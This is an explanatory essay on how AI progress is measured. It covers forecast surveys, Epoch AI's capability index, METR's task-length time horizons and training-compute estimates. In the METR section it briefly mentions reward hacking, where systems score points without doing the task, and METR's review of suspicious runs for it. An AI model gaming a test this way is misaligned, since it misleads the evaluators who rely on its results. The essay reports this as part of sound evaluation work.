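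Wording affects forecasts even when two questions are logically equivalent. Half the respondents had to name the years by which a milestone would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being reached. The other half had to give the chance of reaching it within set periods, such as 10, 20 and 50 years. In 2023 the first group's answers implied a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence within 17 years, while the second group's implied the same chance within 34 years. The published figure averages over both groups, so it depends on how the survey worded the question.

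The method also gives a future date to tasks that AI has already done. For each respondent, the researchers fit a smooth curve, called a gamma distribution, through the three answers and then average the curves. A gamma distribution gives no probability to dates in the past. Grace and colleagues kept the 2016 tasks in later surveys even if AI might already have done them. That may partly explain why forecasts had moved later for 15 of the 18 tasks they compared with 2016.

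### Forecasts and outcomes

Respondents to the 2016 survey expected AI to reach 20 of the 32 milestones within ten years, a period that has now ended. The forecast dates below are when they estimated AI would have a 50% chance of reaching each milestone, rounded to the nearest year.

| Task | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2020 | 2019: Pluribus beat professionals at six-player poker, outside the World Series |
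| Beat the best StarCraft II players at least half the time | 2022 | 2019: AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of players, short of the very best |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a typical shop employee | 2022 | Not reached by then |
| Beat professional testers at all Atari games | 2025 | 2020: Agent57 passed the human score on all 57 games of the standard set |
| Match the best students in the Putnam mathematics contest | 2050 | 2025: a DeepSeek model scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 paper, where the best student got 90 |
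| Routinely prove publishable theorems, and choose which to prove | 2059 | 2026: reached in part |

The forecast dates for games were close or a few years too late, and the date for laundry was too early. The dates for mathematics were far too late, by about 25 years for the Putnam contest. AI systems now clearly prove publishable theorems. Williams describes how OpenAI released about 700 significant results at once in October 2026. But the survey's rule also required AI to come up with the theorems, and much of the recent work has answered questions that people had already posed.

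In 2023 Grace and colleagues added a harder task, which was to solve one of a list of famous unsolved problems, such as the Millennium problems, "without more input from humans". The date by which respondents gave this even odds was later than 2047, the date by which they gave even odds to machines outperforming people at every task. OpenAI did almost exactly what the question described in 2026. On 1 September it started an internal model on all six open Millennium problems, and within about 88 hours up to 10,000 copies working together had solved one. "We didn't expect it to solve any," the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said, according to The Pioneer.

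Under the survey's rule, the milestone is therefore the Navier–Stokes result in September, although OpenAI can't rule out that de-identified data from Buckmaster and Alpöge's use of its products helped improve its models. The more famous Riemann proof in November wouldn't count. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge guided the search himself and credited Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. A list of problems solved with AI should include both results.

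Shorter-range forecasts were little better. In a 2025 survey that *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites, a quarter of the experts put the chance of AI solving a Millennium problem by 2040 at 81%, and another quarter put it at 30%. After Navier–Stokes, superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting contests) gave a 10% chance that anyone would solve another Millennium problem by the end of 2026. The mathematician Terence Tao had speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050. Forecasters seem to have consistently underestimated AI in mathematics, judging by the superforecasters' miss together with the Putnam and theorem forecasts, although a single 10% event is weak evidence on its own.

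The accuracy of AI forecasts has varied by subject. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that forecasters were about right on benchmark scores for 2025 and too low on revenue. Experts surveyed for the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* expected the best accuracy on a hard programming benchmark to reach 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% on one set of the benchmark's questions soon after the survey closed. The questions change over time, so later sets may be harder.

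### The AI effect

The AI effect, often summarised as "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet", is people's tendency to stop seeing a task as a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it. Schmidhuber points out that when Leonardo Torres y Quevedo built a machine for chess endgames in 1914, people thought only intelligent creatures could play chess. After Deep Blue's victory, critics said it had relied on brute force instead of understanding. Reading printed text and recognising speech also went from central problems of AI to ordinary engineering.

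A list written today is therefore likely to leave out older successes that no longer seem impressive, which makes earlier progress look smaller and recent progress look faster. The AI effect can also make the criteria for success stricter. Two months after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the 2016 survey included a new task, which was to beat the best Go players after training on only as many games as they had played. Lee had played perhaps 50,000 games, while AlphaGo had trained on about 100 million. Respondents expected the new task to take another 18 years. It is a good test of how efficiently machines learn, but a list with only this version would show Go as unsolved long after programs had overtaken every human player.

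People are sometimes right to change their minds about whether a task tests general intelligence. Many had expected that a machine able to beat the world chess champion would be intelligent in other ways too, but Deep Blue wasn't. Williams raises the possibility that models could likewise solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. Proving the Riemann hypothesis would then be a poor test of general intelligence, but a proof by AI would still belong on a list of AI's achievements.

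## Placing many tests on one capability scale

A list of dated milestones can't show whether AI improved more in the three years before AlphaGo than in the three years after. Elo ratings in chess do measure differences in skill, even between players who have never met, as long as a chain of shared opponents connects them. Chess puzzles can have Elo ratings too. Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI progress, uses this comparison to explain how benchmarks can be combined on one scale by treating each test as an opponent with its own rating.

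*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to recent AI models, mainly language models. Google DeepMind paid for the work, and some of its researchers took part.

### Joining overlapping tests

The method gives each AI system one number, its capability $C$. Each test gets two numbers, a difficulty $D$ and a slope $\alpha$. The expected score is

$$\text{score} = \sigma\big(\alpha(C - D)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}.$$

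The function $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. When a system's capability equals the test's difficulty, the expected score is 50%. The slope sets how quickly the score rises around that point.

Ho and colleagues estimate a capability of 1.60 for GPT-4 and 2.65 for GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting. On a hypothetical test with $D = 2$ and $\alpha = 3$, GPT-4's expected score would be $\sigma(3 \times (1.60 - 2)) = \sigma(-1.2)$, or about 23%. GPT-5's would be $\sigma(1.95)$, or about 88%.

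We can also use the same calculation to find a test's difficulty from a system's capability, which lets us put a second test on the same scale. Suppose GPT-5 scores 50% on a second, harder test with the same slope. That test's difficulty must be 2.65, the same as GPT-5's capability. If a newer system takes only the harder test and scores 80%, its capability is $2.65 + \ln(0.8/0.2)/3 \approx 3.11$. GPT-4 and the newer system have no test in common, but GPT-5 took both tests, so we can estimate that they are about 1.5 units apart. Comparing them directly on either test would be much less precise, because the newer system would score about 97% on the easier test and GPT-4 about 4% on the harder one.

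The capabilities, difficulties and slopes are all unknown at first, so a computer estimates them together. It starts with every $C$ and $D$ at 0 and every $\alpha$ at 1, calculates each system's score on each test from the formula, and adjusts the values to make the squared differences from the real scores as small as possible. A small penalty discourages extreme values. The fit takes a few seconds. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 systems on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible pairings. They left out systems with results on three benchmarks or fewer, because such systems do little to connect the tests.

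The scores alone don't determine the scale's zero or its unit, just as the same temperature can be given in Celsius or Fahrenheit. Only the difference between $C$ and $D$ matters, so adding the same number to every $C$ and $D$ leaves the expected scores unchanged. So does doubling every $C$ and $D$ while halving every $\alpha$. Ho and colleagues fixed the scale by anchoring it to WinoGrande, a common-sense language test from 2019, setting its difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1. Other choices of anchor gave very similar results.

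### Growth since 2023

The best systems gained 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67), about the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. The estimate doesn't depend on a few particular tests. When Ho and colleagues repeated the fit 100 times, each time dropping some benchmarks at random, the median was 0.54 and 95% of the estimates lay between 0.43 and 0.64.

They also looked for signs that developers had tuned their systems to well-known tests. Systems seemed 0.12 units more capable on benchmarks that developers had reported in their publicity than on others. This difference is less than three months of progress, and chance could explain it. But the comparison used only 19 benchmarks, so it could easily have missed a modest effect. Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, tune more aggressively. If so, the index makes these models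 look closer to proprietary ones than they are.

Epoch AI maintains a version of the scale called the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). According to its *Methodology*, Epoch AI anchors the index by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Those two systems were 0.84 units apart in the 2025 estimates, so one unit on the original scale equals about 24 ECI points, and growth of 0.55 units a year equals about 13 points a year.

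On 4 November 2026 Epoch AI changed the index to a Bayesian method, which produces a range of plausible values for each system instead of a single best fit. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) explain in *The Epoch Brief* that this makes it possible to estimate the probability that one system is more capable than another. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has a 72% chance of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5 and a 99% chance of being more capable than Claude Fable 5.1. The change moved the scores of systems stronger than GPT-4 by only about one point on average.

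The last score below comes from Bogaart and colleagues and the others from Epoch AI's data on the frontier.

| System | Release | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126 | 121–130 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 | anchor |
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 137 | 133–138 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | anchor |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155 | 153–157 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162 | 159–166 |
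| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 174 | – |

The frontier rose 24 points in the 15 months after GPT-5, or about 19 points a year. At the earlier pace of 14 points a year, it would have reached about 168. Claude Fable 5.2 is therefore well ahead of the trend, although Bogaart and colleagues point out that its score is a single data point. GPT-6 Astra held the previous record of 169.

A ten-point gain in a system's index can look large or small depending on the test. Epoch AI compares WeirdML, which asks for machine-learning code for unusual tasks, with ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles. Both have a difficulty of 145.4, but ARC-AGI has a much steeper slope. As a system's index rises from 140 to 150, its expected score goes from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI. A sudden jump on one benchmark is therefore poor evidence of a sudden jump in ability, since the same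 gain may look like steady improvement on another.

### Did progress speed up in 2024?

To look for changes of pace, Ho and colleagues fitted two straight lines to the frontier scores, used a computer to find the date of the break between them, and compared the slopes. Growth rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year at the break, in April 2024. This 1.95-fold acceleration fell just short of the twofold threshold they had set.

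They also tested the detector on simulated data. It usually found a doubling of pace within two or three months. But when the simulated progress was perfectly steady, the detector reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of the record. The April 2024 break is therefore weak evidence of an acceleration on its own.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) provides better evidence. It compared eight kinds of curve by how well each predicted later results that were not used to fit it. Three of four measures showed a clear acceleration: the ECI, a mathematics index, and the time horizon (the length of task that a system completes half the time) published by METR, an AI evaluation organisation. Across these three, separate lines for reasoning models and other models predicted best. Reasoning models work through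 intermediate steps before they answer. The first ones, OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini, came out in September 2024. Since then, according to Epoch AI, the frontier has risen by 14 points a year, against 6 for non-reasoning models.

The break came five months before the first reasoning models, probably because their arrival raised the level of the frontier as well as its slope. A method that joins two lines at a bend cannot represent a jump, so it would put the bend too early. In September 2024, o1-mini scored 136.6 and the best non-reasoning system scored 132.7. A line through the first score with a slope of 14 points a year crosses a line through the second with a slope of 6 points a year about six months earlier, in March 2024.

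The fourth measure, an index built from WeirdML results, showed no acceleration. It could have missed one, because it has only about a year of data from before reasoning models. But the difference could also be real. The three measures that did show an acceleration rely heavily on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers automatically. That makes these subjects well suited to reinforcement learning, in which a system practises and gets a reward for correct answers. WeirdML allows only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that developers have trained for less. The three measures are also not fully independent, since the mathematics index and the ECI share several tests. The evidence for an acceleration in mathematics and programming is strong, but it is too narrow to show that every ability accelerated.

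Growth also accelerated in longer records, but the evidence is less certain. Epoch AI extended the index back to December 2021 and found that it grew by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and 15 afterwards, but warned that estimates from before 2023 are very uncertain. When Ho and colleagues added their own earlier data, their estimate of overall growth fell to 0.42 units a year and their estimate of the acceleration fell to about 1.7-fold.

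By these estimates, the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was about 1.6 times as large as the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, yet many people found it less impressive. Ho and colleagues suggest that the notable models released between GPT-4 and GPT-5 made the later step feel gradual, or that GPT-3 is misplaced on the scale because early data are sparse.

### One number for every ability

If one system has a higher capability than another, the formula gives it a higher expected score on every test. Real results don't always follow this rule. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than the formula predicted on SWE-bench Verified, the software-repair test, while Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which tests whether a model can tell where a picture was taken, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Greg Burnham, in an analysis that Ho and colleagues cite, found a second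 pattern in much the same data. He called it "Claudiness", a combination of strong coding with weaker vision and mathematics.

A single number for each system's overall capability works well for most tests. It accounts for an average of 81% of the variation between systems on benchmarks with more than 40 scores, and 71% on those with more than 25. One plausible reason is that the leading developers use similar methods and data, so their systems tend to improve at many things together.

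People would fit the scale much less well. Most people find ARC-AGI's puzzles easy but would do little better than guessing on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, while many AI models have done well on GPQA and poorly on ARC-AGI. A single ranking can't place people both above and below the same model. The ECI is therefore a poor tool for dating when AI reached "human level", though it works well for comparing similar AI systems.

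Epoch AI has partly addressed the problem by adding separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. A system that does better in mathematics than its other results suggest could have, for example, a mathematics index of 160 and a general index of 155. Epoch AI also warns that a highly specialised system may get a low general score despite being very capable in its own field.

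### Test averages and new tests

The method comes from item response theory, which examiners developed to compare students who had sat different exams. The theory normally uses the result on each question, but Ho and colleagues used each system's average score on a whole benchmark, because question-level results are not available for many benchmarks. This let them include more benchmarks, but it makes the result depend on how the questions are grouped. If someone split a benchmark into two halves of equal difficulty and entered them separately, the same questions would count about twice as much. An average also hides whether two systems with the same score failed the same questions.

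The difficulty of a new test is hard to estimate if all the early scores are close to zero. Suppose the best system has a capability of 2.65 and a new test has a slope of 3. A score of 2% puts the test's difficulty at 3.95, while a score of 5% puts it at 3.63. That gap equals seven months of progress at the average pace. In the middle of the curve, going from 47% to 50% would change the estimate by only 0.04. The slope of a new test is also uncertain, and with a slope of 1.5 the score of 2% would imply a difficulty of 5.2. Ho and colleagues think their difficulty estimates for the newest benchmarks are probably too high for this reason.

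To guard against this, the current index includes a system only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%. Early estimates can still change as more results come in, because every new score affects the whole fit. Gemini 3 Pro is at 154.0 in one release of Epoch AI's data and 153.1 in another. The difference is well within the margin of error, but anyone comparing historical scores should take them all from the same release.

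A deeper assumption is that a unit is the same size everywhere on the scale. In theory, Epoch AI explains, a rise from 100 to 110 is as large as one from 140 to 150. This follows from the choice of an S-shaped curve, but Ho and colleagues found that a straight line with a floor at 0% and a ceiling at 100% fitted the data about equally well. If units near the top of the scale were smaller than those lower down, steady progress would look like an acceleration. The scale's agreement with time horizons is some reassurance, since METR measures those in human working time.

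### Could the scale reach back to the 1990s?

The oldest of the 38 benchmarks, a word-prediction test called LAMBADA, dates from 2016. The main analysis starts in 2023 because Ho and colleagues had results for only a handful of earlier systems.

The formula can be applied to systems from any period, but it needs some systems to have taken more than one of the tests, and such overlap is hard to find in the 1990s. A language model can attempt almost any test written in words, while LeCun's network could only read characters and Deep Blue could only play chess. Without a system that took both kinds of test, the two can't be linked. Each field would need its own anchor, and any comparison between fields would just reflect the choice of anchors.

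Running modern systems on old tests would solve only part of this. Many current models accept pictures, so researchers could give them the MNIST digits and estimate that test's difficulty on the modern scale. They would need to include weak models, because strong ones would score near 100%, where the curve is flat. Even then, placing the 1989 network on the scale would show only which modern model reads digits equally well. Giving the two the same capability score would be misleading, because the modern model could also do many things the network couldn't.

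A separate scale for each field looks more realistic. Chess ratings already provide one. In speech recognition, programs tested on two successive DARPA tasks could link those tasks, if their scores survive. Image recognition has much better overlap, because Recht and colleagues ran many programs on both the old and the new ImageNet pictures. Researchers can also fill gaps by rerunning old programs, as chess enthusiasts have done. Each of these scales could cover decades, but none would measure general capability.

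### Weak links in the public record

Even for recent systems, public measurements overlap less than the size of the record suggests. In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (August 2026) audited a record of 62 systems, hoping to forecast AI milestones by relating capability to training compute. The data couldn't support this, because only seven systems had both a compute estimate and a time horizon from METR. The gaps were systematic, with 19 of the 27 closed systems lacking a compute estimate and all 35 open-weight systems lacking a time horizon.

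The audit tests a problem that affects any long series, though it doesn't examine the ECI, which needs no compute figures. When organisers revise a benchmark, the new version may not measure in the same units as the old one. Costa compared METR's time horizons before and after a revision for seven systems that had both. A doubling on the old version corresponded to about a 2.3-fold rise on the new one, so continuing the old series with the new scores would make progress look about 20% faster with no change in the systems themselves. Because there were so few systems, the 95% confidence interval for that figure is wide, from 2% to 39%.

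A second comparison, between the knowledge test MMLU and its harder successor MMLU-Pro, used only six systems. The result depended on how the scores were expressed. On the log-odds scale, which the capability formula also uses, the slope relating the two tests' scores was 0.98, with no sign of stretching. With plain percentages, it was 1.31. MMLU-Pro also has different questions and more answer options, so the two are more like related tests than versions of the same test.

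Most of the evidence also came from METR's time-horizon programme, which accounted for 52 of the audit's 71 quantitative results (73%). These results share tasks and procedures, so an error in those could affect all 52, and they can't count as independent confirmations. That percentage depends on how Costa selected the record, and a collection built around ordinary benchmarks, such as Epoch AI's, would have a different mix.

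Better links would mostly take planning. Costa calculates that with samples this small, a comparison can reliably detect only a stretch of about 25% or more. Detecting a 10% stretch would take roughly 23 to 31 systems tested on both versions. Choosing systems that range from very weak to very strong could reduce that number, but someone has to run the old ones while they are still available.

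## Measuring capability by the length of tasks

A gap of 20 points on Epoch AI's index means little to anyone who doesn't know the index. METR's time horizon, which closely tracks the index, uses a more familiar unit, the working time of a skilled person. A two-hour horizon refers to the time a person would need, not the time the AI spends working. AI systems are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

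### From timed people to a curve

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced METR's method, which began with a collection of 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as picking which of four files probably contains a password, take a person a few seconds. One 56-minute task is to write a script that converts data from one format to another, and one eight-hour task is to write a much faster version of a program that tests trading strategies. Each task has to be one coherent piece of work, so a thousand one-hour mathematics problems would count as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

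Kwa and colleagues next measured how long the tasks take people, using more than 800 attempts, totalling 2,529 hours, by professionals with an average of about five years' experience. A task's length is normally the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives very slow attempts less weight than an ordinary average would. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long. For 21 tasks without usable timings, the researchers estimated the length themselves.

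Each AI system then attempted every task about eight times, with tools for running code. A program scored the attempts, and any below a set threshold counted as failures. METR now runs six attempts per task, and people review suspicious runs for reward hacking, in which a system gets points without doing the task.

The last step is to fit a curve for each system:

$$P(\text{success}) = \sigma\big(\beta(\ln h - \ln t)\big)$$

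Here $t$ is the time a human takes to do the task, $\sigma$ is the same S-shaped function as in the capability scale, and $\beta$ sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. A computer finds the $h$ and $\beta$ that best match the system's results. When $t = h$, the expression in brackets is zero and the chance of success is 50%, so $h$ is the time horizon. The difficulty of each task is set by how long people take to do it, unlike in Epoch AI's formula.

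The same curve gives an 80% horizon of $h \times 4^{-1/\beta}$, since $\sigma(\ln 4) = 0.8$. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes, which implies a $\beta$ of about 1. The formula for the chance of success then simplifies to $h/(h+t)$, so on a four-hour task the model's chance would be $59/(59+240)$, or about 20%.

A 50% chance of success on tasks of a given length can mean that a system always solves half of them or that it solves each of them half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports a mix of the two for GPT-5, whose horizon METR then put at 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Many users would care more about a 99% horizon, but METR doesn't publish one because measuring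 it would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

### From one hour to 27

Kwa and colleagues measured 13 systems, from GPT-2 in 2019 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025. They needed the very short tasks because systems from before 2023 failed every task that took a person more than a minute. They fitted a straight line to the logarithms of the horizons against release dates, which gave a doubling time of 212 days, or about seven months (95% confidence interval 171 to 249 days). The 80% horizon doubled every 213 days.

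Models improved partly because they recovered better from mistakes. In 12 of 31 failed runs, a version of GPT-4 kept repeating an action that hadn't worked, compared with 2 of 32 failed runs for OpenAI's later model o1.

By November 2026 the pace was much faster. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

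The 2025 study projected a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, for some time between late 2028 and early 2031. Getting there from 27 hours takes about 2.6 more doublings. Even at the original pace of seven months per doubling, that would happen in mid-2028, and at 3.6 months per doubling, around September 2027.

A rough check gives a slightly slower pace than METR's. The horizon grew from 1 hour in March 2025 to 27 hours in November 2026, which is $\log_2 27 \approx 4.75$ doublings in 20 months, or one every 4.2 months. Doubling every 3.6 months would have produced a horizon of about 47 hours.

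### Why the doubling times differ

The rough check uses only two points, while METR fits a line through many systems. The slope of that line depends on which systems it includes and which tasks they attempted. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* announced a revised set of 228 tasks in January 2026, which makes it possible to compare the effect of changing the systems with the effect of changing the tasks.

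| Systems included | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, revised tasks |
|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 196 days | 196 days (old estimates for systems before 2023) |
| From 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| From 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The choice of period affects the doubling time more than the choice of tasks does. On the revised tasks, starting in 2024 instead of 2019 cuts the doubling time by more than half, while changing the tasks over the same period cuts it by about a fifth. The November figure of 3.6 months (about 110 days) and the rough check's figure of about 128 days both fall between the revised figures for periods starting in 2023 and 2024.

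METR had added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53. Afterwards, the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose from 138 to 214 minutes. Lowering the early estimates and raising the late ones makes the line steeper, which is the same stretching that Costa measured. The rough check has a related weakness, because its 1-hour and 27-hour figures come from different sets of tasks.

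Even the software that runs the test can change a model's estimated time horizon. When METR changed that software, GPT-4o's estimate on the same tasks fell from 9.2 to 6.0 minutes and Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164 minutes, although both changes were well within the margins of error.

The drop in doubling time from the original seven months to November's 3.6 therefore reflects both faster progress and changes in the measurement. The table is better evidence of a speed-up, since doubling times are shorter in later periods on both sets of tasks. Epoch AI also found an acceleration.

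### Whose hours?

METR times skilled people who are new to the project. To see how much this unfamiliarity matters, Kwa and colleagues compared how long outside contractors and the software's maintainers took to do a small set of real jobs on METR's own software. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. The AI systems succeeded as often as the curve predicted from the contractors' times, but less often than it predicted from the maintainers' times.

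METR therefore advises people to think of a two-hour task as one that takes a new hire or a freelancer two hours. If the same ratio held for longer tasks, 27 hours of a contractor's work would take an experienced maintainer between 1.5 and 5.4 hours. That is much shorter than the headline figure, but the doubling time would be unchanged if the ratio was the same for short and long tasks.

Uncertainty about the human times also affects the horizons more than the doubling time. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated the analysis with allowances for failed human attempts, small samples and guessed times. Counting the failed attempts raised horizons by 28–47%, and an error in the human times as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But ErnestScribbler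 couldn't test whether stronger people had attempted the harder tasks. If they had, the doubling time could change too.

The time a task takes humans is also an imperfect guide to how hard it is for AI. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results from 26 AI systems on the 228 tasks. They let the data determine how difficulty varies with human time, rather than assuming that it rises in a straight line with the logarithm of that time. They found that difficulty was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their model was also better than METR's at predicting results that had not been used to fit it.

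The best systems crossed most of that flat stretch between GPT-4 in 2023 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025, so the chart probably exaggerates how much they improved in those two years. Growth since then has taken place above the flat stretch, so the flat stretch can't explain it.

### Too few long tasks

The revised set had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14, but METR had timed people on only five of them, and the lengths of the other 26 were estimates. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, illustrates the effect on the results with Claude Opus 4.6, which had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours and a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The system solved so many of the tasks that its few failures gave little indication of where its limit was. In May 2026 METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable on this set.

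In January, Cotra, who works at METR, forecast that the longest horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of 2026. By March, Cotra thought this was much too low, but in November METR reported a horizon of 27 hours, close to the forecast, though measured on different tasks.

Errors in estimated task lengths can bias the trend as well as add noise. When Kwa and colleagues applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, the software-repair test, they had to use estimates of how long each repair would take. The doubling time was about 70 days, compared with 104 days on METR's own tasks for systems from 2024. The estimates were too low for the easiest repairs, which made the weaker systems look worse than they were and the growth look faster. Estimates that were too high for long tasks, by a margin that increased with task length, would also exaggerate growth.

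Timing more people would help, but it is expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two people complete each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost more than $1 million.

### Software with clear answers

Most of METR's tasks involve software, so a long horizon on them may not carry over to other work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied a version of the method to other areas, including self-driving and operating a computer. The trends were similarly exponential, but the horizons were very different, and METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to vary by several orders of magnitude. These results are good evidence that AI is improving outside software too, but they don't support using the software figure as a measure of AI's ability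 at work in general. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* finds that many of the posts that share the chart read it that way.

METR's standard tasks can be scored by a program, which makes them tidier than most jobs. Kwa and colleagues tried to measure this by checking their longer tasks for 16 kinds of "messiness", such as unfamiliar situations and the need to coordinate in real time. The average task had 3.2 and none had more than 8, whereas writing a good research paper would have between 9 and 15. Each additional kind of messiness lowered the success rate by about 8 percentage points, after allowing for the length of the task. But on tasks shorter than an hour, success rates had risen by about 40 percentage points since January 2023 in both the messier and the tidier half.

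That result suggests that messiness shortens the horizon without slowing its growth, at least for mildly messy tasks. The set contained no tasks that were much messier, so the result doesn't show whether the same is true for them.

METR's November update included some tasks that depend on judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier, but such grades are hard to convert into a doubling time.

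### Scored tasks and usable work

Some companies now publish how well AI does on their employees' real assignments. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared figures from OpenAI and Google with horizons estimated from Epoch AI's index. The estimated 80% horizon of the best systems was 26.7 hours for September 2026. Naam calculates that this was 133 times OpenAI's internal figure (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes).

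Much of that gap comes from METR's estimate of 27 hours in November, which was a 50% horizon. In the 2025 study, 80% horizons were about five times shorter. An 80% horizon of about five hours would still be about 27 times OpenAI's internal figure. Some of the remaining gap may be due to assignments that nobody could have completed, an objection that Naam discusses. METR had made sure that a person could complete every task in its original set.

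Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. If that continues, it will undermine the time horizon more than a low starting level would, because METR defends the measure mainly by arguing that trends are similar on messier work. Four months is too short to show whether the slower growth will last.

In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six models on its own work. None of them met the standard it expects of its employees on any of the tasks, according to *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026). When people graded the work by hand against that standard, Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%. The two models score about the same on Epoch AI's capability index, so the index does not reflect a difference that an employer would notice.

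The test covers one research group's work, so the exact percentages may not apply elsewhere. An average of 82% suggests that much of the output was usable after someone had corrected it. Two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre, which is consistent with METR's advice to compare AI with a capable newcomer. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, keep their first attempt and miss the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, so asking a model to check the results would not reliably improve them.

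## Training compute since the 1950s

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a system. Researchers can work it out from a published description, even if the program no longer exists. METR's record, by contrast, begins with GPT-2 in 2019, because testing a system requires running it. Training compute also has the same unit whether the program plays checkers, reads digits or writes software. It is therefore the longest continuous series that covers many kinds of AI, running from the early 1950s to the present.

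Training compute measures an input and is only loosely related to capability. Epoch AI estimates that training the poker program Pluribus in 2019 took about 66 quadrillion ($6.6 \times 10^{16}$) operations, a seventh of what AlexNet had used seven years earlier. AlphaStar, a StarCraft II program from the same year, used more than a million times as many operations as Pluribus, but that doesn't make it a million times more capable. The measure also leaves out programs that don't learn, such as the expert systems of the 1980s, because they had no training run.

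### Two ways to count operations

The first method counts the work itself. If a network needs $F$ operations to produce an answer for one example, and training goes through $N$ examples $E$ times, then

$$C \approx 3 \times F \times N \times E.$$

The 3 is there because back-propagation takes about twice as much arithmetic as producing the answer. The second method starts from the hardware:

$$C \approx \text{chips} \times \text{peak speed} \times \text{time} \times \text{utilisation}.$$

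Utilisation is the share of a chip's top speed that it reaches in practice. It is well below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data.

OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, first published in 2018, estimates AlexNet's training compute by both methods. The network needs about 0.75 billion multiply-and-add steps, or 1.5 billion operations, per picture, and it went through its 1.2 million training pictures 90 times. The first method gives $3 \times 1.5\times10^9 \times 1.2\times10^6 \times 90 \approx 4.9 \times 10^{17}$ operations. The second uses the training time, which was five to six days on two graphics chips, each capable of 1.58 trillion operations a second. Taking 5.5 days and assuming 33% utilisation gives $5.0 \times 10^{17}$. OpenAI published both estimates for five systems, and the larger was never more than 1.5 times the smaller.

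Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the manual for its database, recommends calculating training compute from a model's architecture and the amount of training data when a paper gives enough detail. The alternative is to calculate it from the hardware and training time, but this also requires the share of the hardware's peak speed that was used, which is usually a guess. For most language models, the first method simplifies to six times the number of weights times the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. GPT-3 has 175 billion weights and trained on about 300 billion tokens, which gives roughly $3.2 \times 10^{23}$ operations.

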